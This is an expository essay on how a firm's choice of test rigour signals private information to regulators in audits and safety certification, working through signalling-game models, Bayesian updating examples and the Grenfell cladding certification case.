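# The choice of test rigour as a signal in audits and safety certification

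## What does it mean to signal through the choice of a test?

In economics, signalling occurs when someone who knows more than others takes a visible action and the others draw conclusions from it. In audits and safety certification, that action is often the choice of a test. A firm that wants a licence or a clean audit can often pick the auditor, the laboratory or the trial design, and it usually knows more about its product than the body it has to convince. A regulator who sees a firm ask for a rigorous test may think better of the firm before any result arrives. How sound that inference is depends on whether a firm with a worse product would have asked for the same test.

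*Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (Jiang, 2024) gives the example of a pharmaceutical company that has finished its internal research and animal experiments and must now persuade the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with a clinical trial. The animal data have made the company more or less hopeful about the drug, but it is still uncertain. In this stylised case, the FDA cannot check how hopeful the company is, but it sees the full trial, including the number of patients, the criteria for success and the results. A hopeful company might pay for a large trial, while a doubtful one might prefer a small one that it could pass by luck. If companies do behave this way, the FDA learns something about how hopeful the company is from the trial protocol, months or years before the data come in.

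### The order of play

Formal models reduce the case to two players. The evaluated party (the "sender" in the economic literature) is the company, laboratory or sponsor that has to prove its safety. The regulator (the "receiver") decides whether to license. They play in a fixed order:

1. Chance settles the state, that is, whether the system is safe or unsafe.
2. The evaluated party learns its type, meaning whatever it privately knows about the state.
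3. It chooses a test in public.
4. The test runs, and the result comes out in public.
5. The regulator grants or refuses the licence.

Models differ on what the evaluated party knows at step 2. In some, it knows the state itself. In Jiang's, it only has a better estimate than the regulator, so its type is a probability. For example, one company might think its drug has a 70% chance of being good, while another might think 20%.

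The regulator revises its opinion twice. After step 3 it holds an interim belief, which is the probability of safety given the choice of test alone. After step 4 it holds a posterior, which also accounts for the result. For most of his analysis, Jiang assumes that the interim belief is never enough for approval, so the FDA would refuse a drug without a good trial even if it knew that it faced the most hopeful type of company. This assumption seems right for most safety regulation, and it means that the choice of test can add to the evidence but not replace it.

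Two further assumptions are that every type can choose from the same set of tests and that, once the state is fixed, the result does not depend on what the company privately believes. The second assumption means that a company cannot use the trial's result to disclose its animal data.

### Rigour and toughness

Two numbers describe any pass/fail test: the share of safe systems that pass it, *p*, and the share of unsafe systems that pass it, *q*. If the two are equal, a result gives no information about whether a system is safe. The further apart they are, the more informative a result is. The table lists four invented tests, with likelihood ratios in the last two columns. These measure how many times more probable a result is if the system is safe than if it is unsafe.

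| Test | Safe systems that pass (*p*) | Unsafe systems that pass (*q*) | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Likelihood ratio of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 55% | 1.7 | 0.11 |
| Middling | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| Harsh | 45% | 5% | 9 | 0.58 |
| Searching | 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.11 |

The lenient, middling and harsh tests differ in toughness. The harsh test is harder for safe and unsafe systems alike, but the gap between *p* and *q* is 40 percentage points in all three. Gill and Sgroi (2011), in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, define toughness this way. They hold the gap fixed, call it the test's expertise, and let the failure rate of good products vary. Their example is a software company that can send a new product to a sceptical reviewer or to one who is known to like its work. A pass from the sceptic impresses people and a fail does limited damage, whereas a pass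 from the friendly reviewer impresses people less and a fail does more damage. With a gap of 40 points, the toughest possible test passes 40% of safe systems and no unsafe ones, so a pass proves that a system is safe. The softest passes every safe system and 60% of unsafe ones, so a fail proves that a system is unsafe.

The searching test is more rigorous than the other three, meaning that it separates safe systems from unsafe ones better. The standard definition of "better" comes from the statistician David Blackwell. One test is more informative than another if it is at least as useful for every decision anyone might face, whatever they believed beforehand. Equivalently, someone with the more informative test's results could simulate the other test's results by adding random noise, which cannot improve any decision. For example, if a coin toss turns half of the searching test's fails into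 passes, the pass rate rises from 90% to 95% for safe systems and from 10% to 55% for unsafe ones, which gives the lenient test. If a coin toss instead turns half of the passes into fails, the result is the harsh test.

For pass/fail tests, Jiang states Blackwell's condition in terms of the two pass rates. For one test to rank above another, a pass on it must be at least as strong a sign of safety as a pass on the other, and a fail at least as strong a sign of danger. The searching test meets both conditions against each of the other three. Those three cannot be ranked against one another, because a pass is the strongest sign of safety on the harsh test, while a fail is the strongest sign of danger on the lenient one. A regulator's preference among them will depend on its initial doubts about safety and on which mistake it fears more.

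*Bayesian signaling* (Hedlund, 2014) uses a narrower notion, called precision. One pass/fail test is more precise than another if it passes at least as many of the safe systems and no more of the unsafe ones. The searching test is more precise than the middling one, but not more precise than the lenient one, because it passes 90% of safe systems and the lenient test passes 95%. So a theorem that safer parties choose more precise tests does not directly apply to a choice between the lenient and searching tests, although Blackwell's ordering ranks them.

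People use words like "strict" and "demanding" for both rigorous tests and tough ones, but a regulator has to distinguish the two. Adding patients to a trial makes it more rigorous, while raising the score that counts as success, with the same patients, mostly makes it tougher.

### Equilibrium, and beliefs about choices that nobody makes

To interpret a choice of test, the regulator has to ask which types would make it, but that depends on how the regulator will interpret it. Game theorists deal with this circularity by looking for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a set of choices and beliefs that are consistent with each other. In this equilibrium, each type picks the test that serves it best, given how the regulator will respond. The regulator makes the best decision given its beliefs, which it updates by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

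In a separating equilibrium different types choose different tests, so the choice gives the type away. In a pooling equilibrium all types choose the same test and the regulator learns only from the result. A semi-separating equilibrium lies between these: some riskier parties imitate safer ones, and a rigorous choice raises the regulator's opinion without settling the type. (Jiang uses the term "partial pooling" for any equilibrium in which some types share a test and others do not.)

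Different types of company choose different tests when they stand to gain different amounts from them. Suppose that tests are free and that a pass earns a licence. The middling test passes 70% of good drugs and 30% of bad ones, while the searching test passes 90% and 10%. A company that gives its drug a 70% chance of being good has a 58% chance of passing the middling test (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%) and a 66% chance of passing the searching one. For a company that gives its drug only a 20% chance of being good, the figures are 38% and 26%. Moving to the searching test therefore raises the first company's chance of a licence by 8 percentage points and lowers the second's by 12.

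If safer types always gain more, or lose less, than riskier types from a more rigorous test, economists say the game satisfies single-crossing. The name comes from a graph on which the indifference curves of two types cross at most once. In Jiang's model, the condition always holds if tests are free but can fail if they cost money.

Single-crossing alone does not rule out perverse outcomes. Suppose four in five companies are hopeful, so the regulator's starting belief is 60%, and the regulator grants a licence when its belief is at least 75%. Only the middling and searching tests are available, and every company takes the middling one. A pass raises the regulator's belief to 78%, so companies that pass get their licences.

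No company ever asks for the searching test, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the regulator should believe about one that does. Suppose the regulator takes any such request as a sign of a doubtful company. Then even a pass on the searching test raises its confidence in the company only to 69%, so it refuses the licence and no company has a reason to ask. This meets all the requirements of equilibrium, but it depends on the regulator treating a request for a better test as a bad sign, and experience will never correct that belief because no company makes the request.

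Refinements are rules for excluding equilibria of this sort. The best known is the intuitive criterion, from Cho and Kreps (1987), *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*. Under this criterion, the regulator considers who could possibly gain from the unexpected choice. In the example, the doubtful company already has a 38% chance of a licence. With the searching test it would have 26% at most, even if the regulator mistook it for a hopeful one. The hopeful company could raise its chance from 58% to 66%. Since only a hopeful company could gain by requesting the searching test, the regulator should treat a request as coming from one. Hopeful companies then do request it, so the original equilibrium no longer holds.

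The types still do not separate. Once the hopeful companies have moved to the searching test, the regulator is only 37% confident in a company that passes the middling test, which is too low to grant a licence. The doubtful companies therefore follow, and all the companies pool on the searching test. The regulator gets better evidence from the test results but still learns nothing from a company's choice of test.

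A stronger refinement, D1, goes back to *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (Banks and Sobel, 1987), which proposed an extra restriction on beliefs about choices off the equilibrium path. D1 also covers cases in which several types might gain from the unexpected choice. If one type would gain under a wider range of regulator beliefs than another, the regulator should not attribute the choice to the other type. Hedlund's results rely on the intuitive criterion and Jiang's on D1. Both rules are assumptions about how regulators reason, and a real agency that distrusts any unusual request could keep a bad equilibrium going for a long time.

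### Three simpler games

The idea of a signal in economics comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). In its example, less able workers are worth 1 to an employer, and *y* units of education cost them *y*. Able workers are worth 2, and the same education costs them *y*/2. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everybody else, so reaching the cutoff raises the wage by 1. Less able workers therefore choose not to reach it if *y\** is above 1, while able workers choose to reach it if *y\** is below 2. Any cutoff between 1 and 2 separates the two groups, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

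Spence's critical assumption is that able people give up less to acquire the signal. A choice of test can work on the same principle, but part of the loss comes from the test itself, because a company that expects to fail a trial stands to lose from it even if the trial is free. The test also produces evidence that a regulator sees before it decides, whereas Spence's employer sets the wage after seeing the worker's education and finds out how good the worker is only after hiring. In Spence's model, raising the education cutoff within the range that separates able workers from the rest uses up resources without improving the sorting. A more rigorous trial may be wasteful too, but it produces better data about the drug.

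Voluntary disclosure works differently, because the informed party already has the facts and can show them. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who may withhold data about his product but may not misreport them, and a buyer who can tell when something is missing. Sellers with excellent data will show them, so those who stay silent are worse on average. The best of the silent sellers then prefer to show their data too, and this repeats until the buyer infers the worst from silence. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom proves that the salesman discloses everything relevant in every sequential equilibrium (a concept closely related to perfect Bayesian equilibrium), and he credits essentially the same argument to Grossman, who published it in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981).

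The result depends heavily on the buyer knowing that the seller has findings to disclose. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2016), the seller's inquiries are sometimes inconclusive. A seller with bad findings can then stay silent, and the buyer may believe that the seller found nothing.

A company can't prove how optimistic it privately is about its drug, so Milgrom's unravelling cannot begin. In Hedlund's model, its choice of test still reveals that optimism, unless the test is good enough to reveal the drug's true quality by itself. Hedlund also finds that only a doubtful company would ever choose a test that reveals nothing, much as only the worst seller stays silent in Milgrom's model. Unlike that silence, however, an uninformative test is not the worst news a regulator can get. If doubtful companies run no informative test, some result of the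 hopeful company's test must leave the regulator with a lower opinion of its drug than an uninformative test would.

In Bayesian persuasion, the party that designs the test knows no more than its audience. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both think that a defendant is guilty with probability 30%. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt. If the investigation always found the truth, 30% of defendants would be convicted. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones, which amounts to 60% of all defendants. Half of that group is guilty, so the judge convicts all of them, even knowing how the investigation was designed.

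The prosecutor has chosen a test with *p* at 100% and *q* at 43%. The judge takes the test's bias into account, but she learns nothing from his choice of it, because he had no private information when he chose. If he had read a confession beforehand, she would have to ask why he wanted that particular test.

### What the regulator has to see

Everything so far assumes that the regulator sees both the true choice of test and the true result. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor has a legal duty to report the full outcome of the investigation. Hedlund requires the evaluated party to commit to its choice of test, so it may not run one in private, look at the outcome and then pick another. He gives the example of drug companies, which must register the design of a clinical trial before they carry it out.

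If the regulator does not see the company's true choice, it draws the wrong inferences from both the result and the choice of test. Suppose that a company can secretly run the searching test five times, with independent errors, and publish one pass. An unsafe drug now passes 41% of the time instead of 10%, so a pass is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The doubtful company's chance of a pass rises from 26% to 53%, well above its 38% chance on the middling test. It will therefore ask for the searching test, and the request will no longer distinguish it from other companies.

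Falsified results also weaken the signal, and more directly, because a company that can turn a fail into a pass has no reason to avoid the most rigorous test.

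## How should a regulator combine the choice of test with its result?

A regulator that sees both the chosen test and its result can update its estimate of safety on the choice first, then on the result. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which are the probability that a system is safe divided by the probability that it is unsafe. A 70% chance of safety gives odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33.

Take any test *c* and any result *r*. The probability that a system is safe, that its maker chooses *c* and that the result is *r* is a product of three probabilities: that a system is safe, that the maker of a safe system chooses *c*, and that a safe system whose maker chose *c* then gets *r*. The same product can be written for unsafe systems. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds after both observations:

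> posterior odds = prior odds × [P(*c* | safe) / P(*c* | unsafe)] × [P(*r* | safe, *c*) / P(*r* | unsafe, *c*)]

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio of the choice, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the interim odds. The second is the likelihood ratio of the result under the chosen test, and multiplying the interim odds by it gives the posterior odds.

This is Bayes' rule applied twice, and it holds whatever the firm knows or wants. The hard part is estimating the two ratios. The first depends on how firms behave. For the second, a regulator would normally use the test's published pass rates. This is valid only if the result is independent of the firm's private knowledge, given the state. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, assume this in their model of voluntary testing, as Jiang does for drug trials.

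### A worked example

Suppose 4,000 firms apply for licences. Half are hopeful and put the chance that their system is safe at 90%. The other half are doubtful and put it at 50%. Both groups judge their own chances correctly, so 2,800 of the systems are safe. The regulator cannot tell the groups apart, so it starts by giving each system a 70% chance of being safe.

Each firm must take one of two tests. Both pass 95% of safe systems, but the rigorous test passes 10% of unsafe ones, while the lax test passes 60%. Assume for now that 80% of hopeful firms and 30% of doubtful firms choose the rigorous test.

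The rigorous test then attracts 1,600 hopeful firms, 1,440 of them with safe systems, and 600 doubtful firms, 300 of them with safe systems. In total, 1,740 of the 2,200 systems are safe, so the regulator's interim belief is 79%. The lax test attracts 400 hopeful firms and 1,400 doubtful ones. Of their 1,800 systems, 1,060 are safe, so the interim belief is 59%. The table shows the firms' test results, and its last column gives the belief of a regulator that ignores the choice of test.

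| What the regulator has seen | Safe systems | Unsafe systems | Belief in safety | Belief if it ignores the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous test chosen | 1,740 | 460 | 79% | 70% |
| Rigorous test, pass | 1,653 | 46 | 97% | 96% |
| Rigorous test, fail | 87 | 414 | 17% | 11% |
| Lax test chosen | 1,060 | 740 | 59% | 70% |
| Lax test, pass | 1,007 | 444 | 69% | 79% |
| Lax test, fail | 53 | 296 | 15% | 23% |

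A pass on the lax test leaves the regulator slightly less confident that the system is safe than it was before the firm applied, at 69.4% instead of 70%. The makers of 38% of safe systems and 62% of unsafe ones choose the lax test, so that choice has a likelihood ratio of 0.61. Safe systems pass the test 95% of the time and unsafe ones 60%, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.58. The product of the two ratios is 0.97, and a combined ratio below 1 lowers the regulator's confidence.

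The direction of that small change depends on the assumed shares. If 75% of hopeful firms chose the rigorous test instead of 80%, a lax pass would leave the regulator at 71%. In both cases, a lax pass leaves the regulator well below the 79% it would reach using the published pass rates alone.

The choice of test matters little after a rigorous pass, because the result already removes most of the doubt. After a fail, including the choice reverses which failure looks worse. On the result alone, a system that failed the rigorous test looks worse than one that failed the lax test (11% against 23%). With the choice included, it looks slightly better (17% against 15%), because firms that choose the rigorous test are safer to begin with.

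The regulator cannot learn more from the choice than the firms themselves know. In this example, the interim belief must lie between 50% and 90%, and it reaches those limits only if all hopeful firms choose one test and all doubtful firms choose the other. With that separation, the regulator's belief would be 61% after a pass on the lax test and 33% after a fail on the rigorous test.

### Why one choice can reassure only if another alarms

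The two interim beliefs, weighted by the share of firms choosing each test, average to the prior. The 55% of firms that choose the rigorous test raise the regulator's belief by 9 percentage points, and the 45% that choose the lax test lower it by 11. Kartik and colleagues start from the general principle that someone who updates by Bayes' rule cannot expect new information to move their belief in a particular direction.

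A regulator that gives firms credit for choosing the rigorous test has to think less of those that choose the lax one. The less common choice changes the regulator's belief more. Suppose that 95% of firms chose the rigorous test and that the remaining 5% were all doubtful. A lax choice would then cut the regulator's belief from 70% to 50%, while a rigorous choice would raise it only to 71%.

This average holds only from the regulator's point of view. A firm knows more, so it can predict which way the result will tend to move the regulator's belief. In the worked example, the regulator puts the probability of safety at 79% after seeing a firm choose the rigorous test. A doubtful firm that chose this test has a 52.5% chance of passing, so it expects the result to lower the regulator's belief to 59% on average. A hopeful firm that chose it expects the belief to rise to about 87%. Kartik and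 colleagues prove more generally that if two people start from different beliefs, each expects evidence to move the other's belief towards their own, and expects it to move further if the test is more informative. With only two states, safe and unsafe, their theorem needs no further conditions.

### When one of the two steps adds nothing

If every firm knows for certain whether its system is safe, and all firms with safe systems choose the rigorous test while all the others choose the lax one, a firm's choice reveals whether its system is safe. The regulator's interim belief that the system is safe is then either 100% or 0%, and no test result can change it. Five per cent of safe systems would still fail the rigorous test, and the regulator would be right to license them anyway. But if it licensed on the choice alone, firms with unsafe systems would want to choose the rigorous test too. They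 would keep choosing the lax test only if something other than the result, such as a higher cost for unsafe firms, deterred them from the rigorous one.

In the worked example, the result still matters even if hopeful and doubtful firms always choose different tests, because the firms themselves are unsure. A test can show that a hopeful firm is one of the unlucky 10%.

The result can also override whatever the regulator inferred from the choice of test. If a test never errs, its result takes the regulator to certainty from any interim belief strictly between 0% and 100%. In Hedlund's model, this guarantees every type of firm a minimum expected payoff, because a firm can choose a test that fully reveals the state and so make its expected payoff independent of the regulator's interim belief.

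The choice of test also has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so adds nothing, if the firm knows no more than its audience, like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) adds a caveat for cases in which the firm can run several tests and show only some of them. An unexpected test may then change the regulator's estimate of how many tests the firm ran, and so its suspicions about the results it has not seen. Even a choice the firm made in complete ignorance could therefore lower the regulator's confidence.

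### Tests chosen around a known weakness

The published pass rates are the right ones to use if the result depends only on whether the system is safe and which test it takes. Two unsafe systems that take the same test must then have the same chance of passing, whatever their makers know. This is plausible for a drug that does not work, in a trial with randomly assigned patients. It is much less plausible if "unsafe" covers many different flaws, the firm knows which flaw its system has, and the tests differ in which flaws they can detect.

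Suppose that some firms with unsafe systems know the flaw and choose the lax test because it will miss that flaw. If these firms account for three-quarters of the unsafe systems that take the lax test and always pass, while the rest pass at the published rate of 60%, then 90% of the unsafe systems pass. Of the 740 unsafe systems in the table, 666 now pass instead of 444. After a lax pass, the regulator should put the probability that the system is safe at 60%, down from 69% and barely above the 59% it held before seeing the result. A fail is also weaker evidence, lowering the probability to 42% instead of 15%, because few of the unsafe systems now fail.

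A regulator that keeps using the published rate may be badly misled by the results. In the original example, 81% of the firms that took the lax test passed it, but now 93% do. If the regulator still believes that the test fails 40% of unsafe systems, it must conclude from this pass rate that about 94% of these firms are safe, when the true figure is 59%.

A rigorous test has the same problem, because it also misses some flaws. In the example, the 10% of unsafe systems that pass the rigorous test may share a flaw that it misses, and a firm that knows its system has that flaw could choose the test for that reason. If half of the 460 unsafe firms that choose the rigorous test were certain to pass, the regulator's belief that a system is safe after it passes would fall from 97% to 87%.

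In *On the value of persuasion by experts*, Alonso and Câmara (2018) ask whether a sender benefits from learning something in private before it selects a test, rather than how the regulator should update. Their model allows the test's result to be correlated with the private information in any way, even once the state is fixed. For instance, a sender may be able to submit a test whose outcome it has already seen.

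In one example, a prosecutor knows that a defendant has a secret offshore account. The account is equally likely to be in country A or country B, and the money is equally likely to be legal or corrupt. The judge convicts only if certain of guilt, and the prosecutor can investigate the banks of only one country. If she does not know where the account is, she picks the right country half the time and wins a conviction in 25% of cases. If a private source tells her the country, she wins in 50%. The bank investigation is the same in both cases, but with the source's information it exposes every guilty defendant instead of half of them.

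A firm that wants to pass a safety test would use knowledge of its system's flaws to avoid the tests that would reveal them. Suppose the system has a flaw in one of two components and each available test examines only one of them. A firm that doesn't know which component is flawed will choose the test of that component half the time and fail. A firm that knows will choose the test of the sound component and pass.

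The difficulty comes from describing the state too coarsely. If the regulator distinguishes "flaw in the first component" from "flaw in the second", the result once again depends only on the state and the test. The regulator can then apply the two-step update to the longer list of states if it can estimate how often firms with each flaw choose each test. This is hard because firms may know of flaws that the regulator has never thought of.

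Correlation can also make the choice of test redundant. Alonso and Câmara call private information "strongly redundant" if the result of any available test contains all of it. The location of the account is an example, because investigating either country reveals which of the two holds it. A judge who has seen the findings learns nothing more from the prosecutor's choice of where to look. A safety test would have this property if its report included everything the firm had found out beforehand.

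A certificate can leave out a weakness that the manufacturer knows about, as happened with the cladding on Grenfell Tower, a London block that burned in 2017. The manufacturer, Arconic, sold its Reynobond 55 PE panels for use in two forms, riveted flat or bent into a "cassette" that hung on rails. According to Inside Housing, tests in 2005 showed that the cassette form performed disastrously in fire. Arconic did not tell the British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products, and obtained a certificate implying that both forms met the relevant standards. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* adds that the company kept quoting a fire rating that was true only of the riveted form.

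The inquiry found that by the summer of 2011 Arconic was well aware that the cassettes were considerably more dangerous than the riveted panels. In a statement to CBS News, the company denied selling an unsafe product and said that its test reports were publicly available. The case concerns a withheld result as much as a choice of test. Still, anyone who used the riveted panel's rating to judge a building clad in cassettes was relying on a test that could not detect the cassettes' greater danger.

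Firms can also tamper with what they submit, so the result can depend on more than the state and the test. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) describes a model by Perez-Richet and Skreta in which the tested party can falsify a test's inputs at a cost. The best test in that model sets its pass mark above the true standard, so that even qualified parties have to make some effort to pass. The relevant pass rate for the regulator's update is then the rate after firms have done whatever falsifying they find worthwhile.

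### Mistakes in applying the formula

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) calls a belief "naive" if it accounts for the disclosed tests and their outcomes but not for the sender's strategy. In the worked example, the naive belief that a system is safe after it passes the lax test is 79%. A regulator that licenses at 75% would license all 1,451 systems that pass the lax test, of which 444 are unsafe. If the regulator also accounted for the choice of test, its belief would be 69% and it would refuse them.

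If a regulator is 69% confident in a firm after the firm passes a lax test, that figure already takes the choice of test into account. Marking the firm down again for choosing a lax test counts the same evidence twice and lowers the figure to 58%, which is too low.

The regulator can also count the prior twice. Suppose a laboratory starts from the same 70% as the regulator and reports a probability of safety instead of a pass or a fail, so that it reports 79% for a lax pass. If the regulator multiplies the odds from this report by its own interim odds, based on the choice of test, it gets 84%, which is too high because both figures already include the prior. Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, give the correct formula in an extension of their model to privately informed senders. For each state, the regulator multiplies the belief based on the choice by the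 belief based on the result and divides by the prior. This gives 0.589 × 0.787 / 0.7 = 0.662 for "safe" and 0.411 × 0.213 / 0.3 = 0.292 for "unsafe". Rescaling these to add up to one gives a 69% probability of safety.

A subtler kind of double counting occurs when the choice and the result depend on the same data. A firm might run the first half of a trial in private, complete the trial because the early results were good, and then report all the data. If the regulator infers good early results from the firm's decision and then gives the complete data full weight, it counts the first half twice. The second ratio in the formula must be conditional on the firm's choice, but the published pass rates in this case are not.

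The example assumed shares of 80% and 30%, but a regulator cannot pick such figures freely, because they must be consistent with how it responds to the choice of test. Hedlund considers only pure-strategy equilibria, in which all firms of the same type choose the same test. For the two groups here, the interim belief after a test that firms use would then be 90%, 50% or 70%, not the 79% that the assumed shares give.

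Suppose again that the regulator licenses at 75%, so that a rigorous pass earns a licence and a lax pass does not. If both tests were free, every firm would choose the rigorous one, and the assumed shares would be wrong. The shares would be about right if the extra cost of the rigorous test varied evenly across firms, from 32% to 100% of the value of a licence. A hopeful firm has an 86.5% chance of passing the rigorous test, so it would pay up to 86.5% of the licence's value to take it, and about 80% of hopeful firms face an extra cost lower than that. A doubtful firm has a 52.5% chance of passing, and about 30% of doubtful firms face an extra cost below 52.5% of the licence's value.

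The same costs and licensing rule also support another outcome. If every firm takes the lax test, the choice carries no information, so the naive belief is correct. A pass raises the regulator's belief from 70% to 79%, and the firm gets its licence. No firm would switch to the rigorous test, which is more expensive and harder to pass. The regulator cannot tell from the costs and the rule alone which outcome it is in, so it also needs to know how firms actually choose. If it later learns which systems were safe, it can estimate the choice's likelihood ratio by comparing how often the makers of safe and unsafe systems chose each test, without needing to know how hopeful any of them were.

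Even accurate estimates of the shares of parties that choose a test go out of date when the test changes. In Kartik and colleagues' model, a party decides whether to take a single costly test and is paid according to the market's final estimate of its quality. In equilibrium, the parties that take the test are those whose private optimism about their quality is above a certain level. If the test becomes more informative, fewer parties take it, because the least optimistic party in the group that takes the test is less confident in its own quality than the market is in the group's. That party expects a more informative test to lower the market's estimate towards its own.

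## When do safer parties choose more rigorous tests?

In Kartik and colleagues' model, a firm decides only whether to take one costly test of fixed accuracy. Hedlund's 2014 working paper lets the evaluated party choose any test, at no cost. The party is one of two types, hopeful or doubtful, and neither type knows for certain whether its system is safe. Its payoff rises with the regulator's final belief that the system is safe, without a jump at any threshold.

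One of Hedlund's examples is a firm that launches new software and sets the length and functions of a free trial. The firm knows better than its customers how easy the software is to use, and presumably earns more the better they think of it after the trial. A plant operator is in a similar position if the regulator inspects less often the more it trusts the operator. This is not the case when the regulator can only grant or refuse a licence, and whether safer parties choose more rigorous tests then has a different answer.

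Hedlund proves that in every equilibrium surviving the intuitive criterion, the types either separate or both choose tests that never err.

### Why a hopeful party gains more from precision

If a hopeful and a doubtful party choose the same test and get the same result, the regulator forms the same belief about both and treats them identically. The parties differ only in how likely they think each result is. Each party's expected payoff is therefore an average of its expected payoff if its system is safe and its expected payoff if the system is unsafe, weighted by how likely it thinks each case is.

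A more precise test widens the gap between those two numbers. Suppose a party's payoff is the square root of the regulator's posterior, so a posterior of 25% is worth 0.5 and a posterior of 100% is worth 1. Returns diminish, since the first 25 points of belief are worth as much as the other 75. Suppose also that the regulator's interim belief is 70% and that tests are symmetric, meaning that an 80% accurate test passes 80% of safe systems and fails 80% of unsafe ones.

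With the 80% accurate test, a party's expected payoff is 0.88 if its system is safe and 0.68 if it is not. With a 90% accurate test, the figures are 0.92 and 0.51. Switching to the 90% test slightly lowers the expected payoff of a hopeful party, which gives its system a 70% chance of being safe, from 0.82 to 0.80. For a doubtful party, which gives its system a 30% chance, the payoff falls from 0.74 to 0.63. Both parties prefer the 80% test, but the doubtful party loses about five times as much by switching.

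This comparison keeps the interim belief fixed at 70%. In practice, a party that asks for a better test also hopes to raise the interim belief. Figueroa and Guadalupi (2023), in *Signaling through tests*, study a firm that knows its product's quality and chooses how informative a public pass/fail test will be. A more informative test hurts the good firm less than the bad one, because the good firm fails less often. But a higher interim belief may benefit either firm more, depending on the market's initial belief, so single-crossing does not hold everywhere.

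For example, suppose a test is 80% accurate and a firm's payoff is the market's posterior belief that it is good. If the interim belief rises from 10% to 20%, the posterior rises by 19 percentage points after a pass but only 3 after a fail. The good firm usually passes, so it gains 16 points on average, while the bad firm gains 6. If the interim belief instead rises from 80% to 90%, the posterior rises by only 3 points after a pass, which was already convincing, and by 19 after a fail. The bad firm then gains 16 points on average and the good firm 6.

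Hedlund says the main difficulty in his proof is this uncertainty about who benefits more from the better interim belief. He solves it by showing that there is always a test precise enough for the effect of precision to dominate.

### Testing enough to deter imitators

The table continues the square-root example, assuming that the regulator takes the choice of test as proof that a party is hopeful and so has an interim belief of 70%. The last column gives the payoff of a doubtful party that makes the same choice to be mistaken for a hopeful one.

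| Accuracy of the test | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail | Hopeful party's payoff | Doubtful imitator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 70% | 70% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 90% | 37% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 95% | 21% | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 94.7% | 98% | 12% | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Suppose that half of all parties are hopeful and that nobody runs an informative test. The regulator then believes that each system is safe with probability 50%, and every party gets √0.5, or 0.71. If the regulator inferred from a request for the 80% test that the party was hopeful, both types would want to request it, because they would get 0.82 and 0.74, which are both above 0.71. The intuitive criterion therefore doesn't restrict what the regulator can infer from such a request.

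A doubtful party that requested the 90% test would get at most 0.63, less than it already has, while a hopeful party could get 0.80. Under the intuitive criterion, the request must therefore come from a hopeful party, which rules out the pooling equilibrium.

The same argument works against any test that both types share, except a perfect one. Each type can always choose a perfect test instead, so neither would stay with a shared test that left it worse off. Hedlund starts with a slightly more precise test, which both types would like to be seen choosing, and raises its precision until the doubtful type drops out. The hopeful type always drops out at a higher precision.

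In a separating equilibrium, the doubtful party tests as it would if the regulator knew its type, because the regulator will recognise it anyway. In the example, the doubtful party runs no informative test, so the regulator's belief stays at 30% and the party's payoff is √0.3, or about 0.55.

The hopeful party would also prefer to run no informative test if the regulator knew its type. That would give it √0.7, or 0.84. But a doubtful party could copy this choice and get 0.84 as well. To deter imitation, the hopeful party has to choose a test that gives an imitator an expected payoff of no more than 0.55. Among symmetric tests, this requires an accuracy of about 94.7%. An imitator would fail such a test 68% of the time, and a hopeful party 32% of the time. The test is free, so only the risk of failing deters the doubtful party. The hopeful party's expected payoff is 0.78, compared with the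 0.84 it would get if the regulator knew its type.

Hedlund's theorem also allows asymmetric tests, and the hopeful party's best test is one of these. It passes about 93% of safe systems and no unsafe ones. This raises the party's payoff only from 0.780 to 0.781, so the restriction to symmetric tests makes little difference.

The accuracy needed depends more on how doubtful the other party is. If that party gave its system a 50% chance of being safe, a test that is about 91% accurate would deter it. If it gave its system a 10% chance, the hopeful party would need a test that is about 98% accurate, because a party with little to lose by being recognised is harder to deter.

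After a fail on the 94.7% test, the regulator's belief is 12%, compared with 30% for a party that ran no informative test. If no result could leave the belief below 30%, the doubtful party would always imitate the safer one. So a regulator in this setting should think better of a firm for choosing a rigorous test, but should not excuse a fail because of that choice.

The regulator gains from not knowing the party's type in advance. If it knew, neither party would run an informative test, and it would have to act on beliefs of 70% and 30%. Without that knowledge, it still learns the type from the choice of test, and it also gets the results of a 94.7% accurate test on every hopeful party's system. Hedlund notes that a drug company with good early research would like to show it to the FDA before choosing a trial protocol, but the FDA might do better not to look. An unsupported claim to be hopeful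 would change nothing, because a doubtful company would say the same.

In Hedlund's model, whether the two types separate depends on the shape of the payoff curve. Suppose a straight line joins the party's payoff when the regulator is sure that its system is unsafe to its payoff when the regulator is sure that it is safe. If the curve never rises above this line, both types want a perfect test, so they don't separate. This happens, for example, if the payoff is the square of the posterior instead of the square root. A party known to be hopeful would then get 0.49 without an informative test and 0.70 with a perfect one.

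The journal version, *Bayesian persuasion by a privately informed sender* (Hedlund, 2017), uses D1 instead of the intuitive criterion and finds the same two cases. If a perfect test is best for every type, the result reveals the state. Otherwise, each type chooses a different test, and the types use strictly more informative tests than they would if the regulator also had their private information. This always makes the evaluated party worse off and the regulator better off, whereas the working paper shows that the regulator benefits only for large classes of payoffs.

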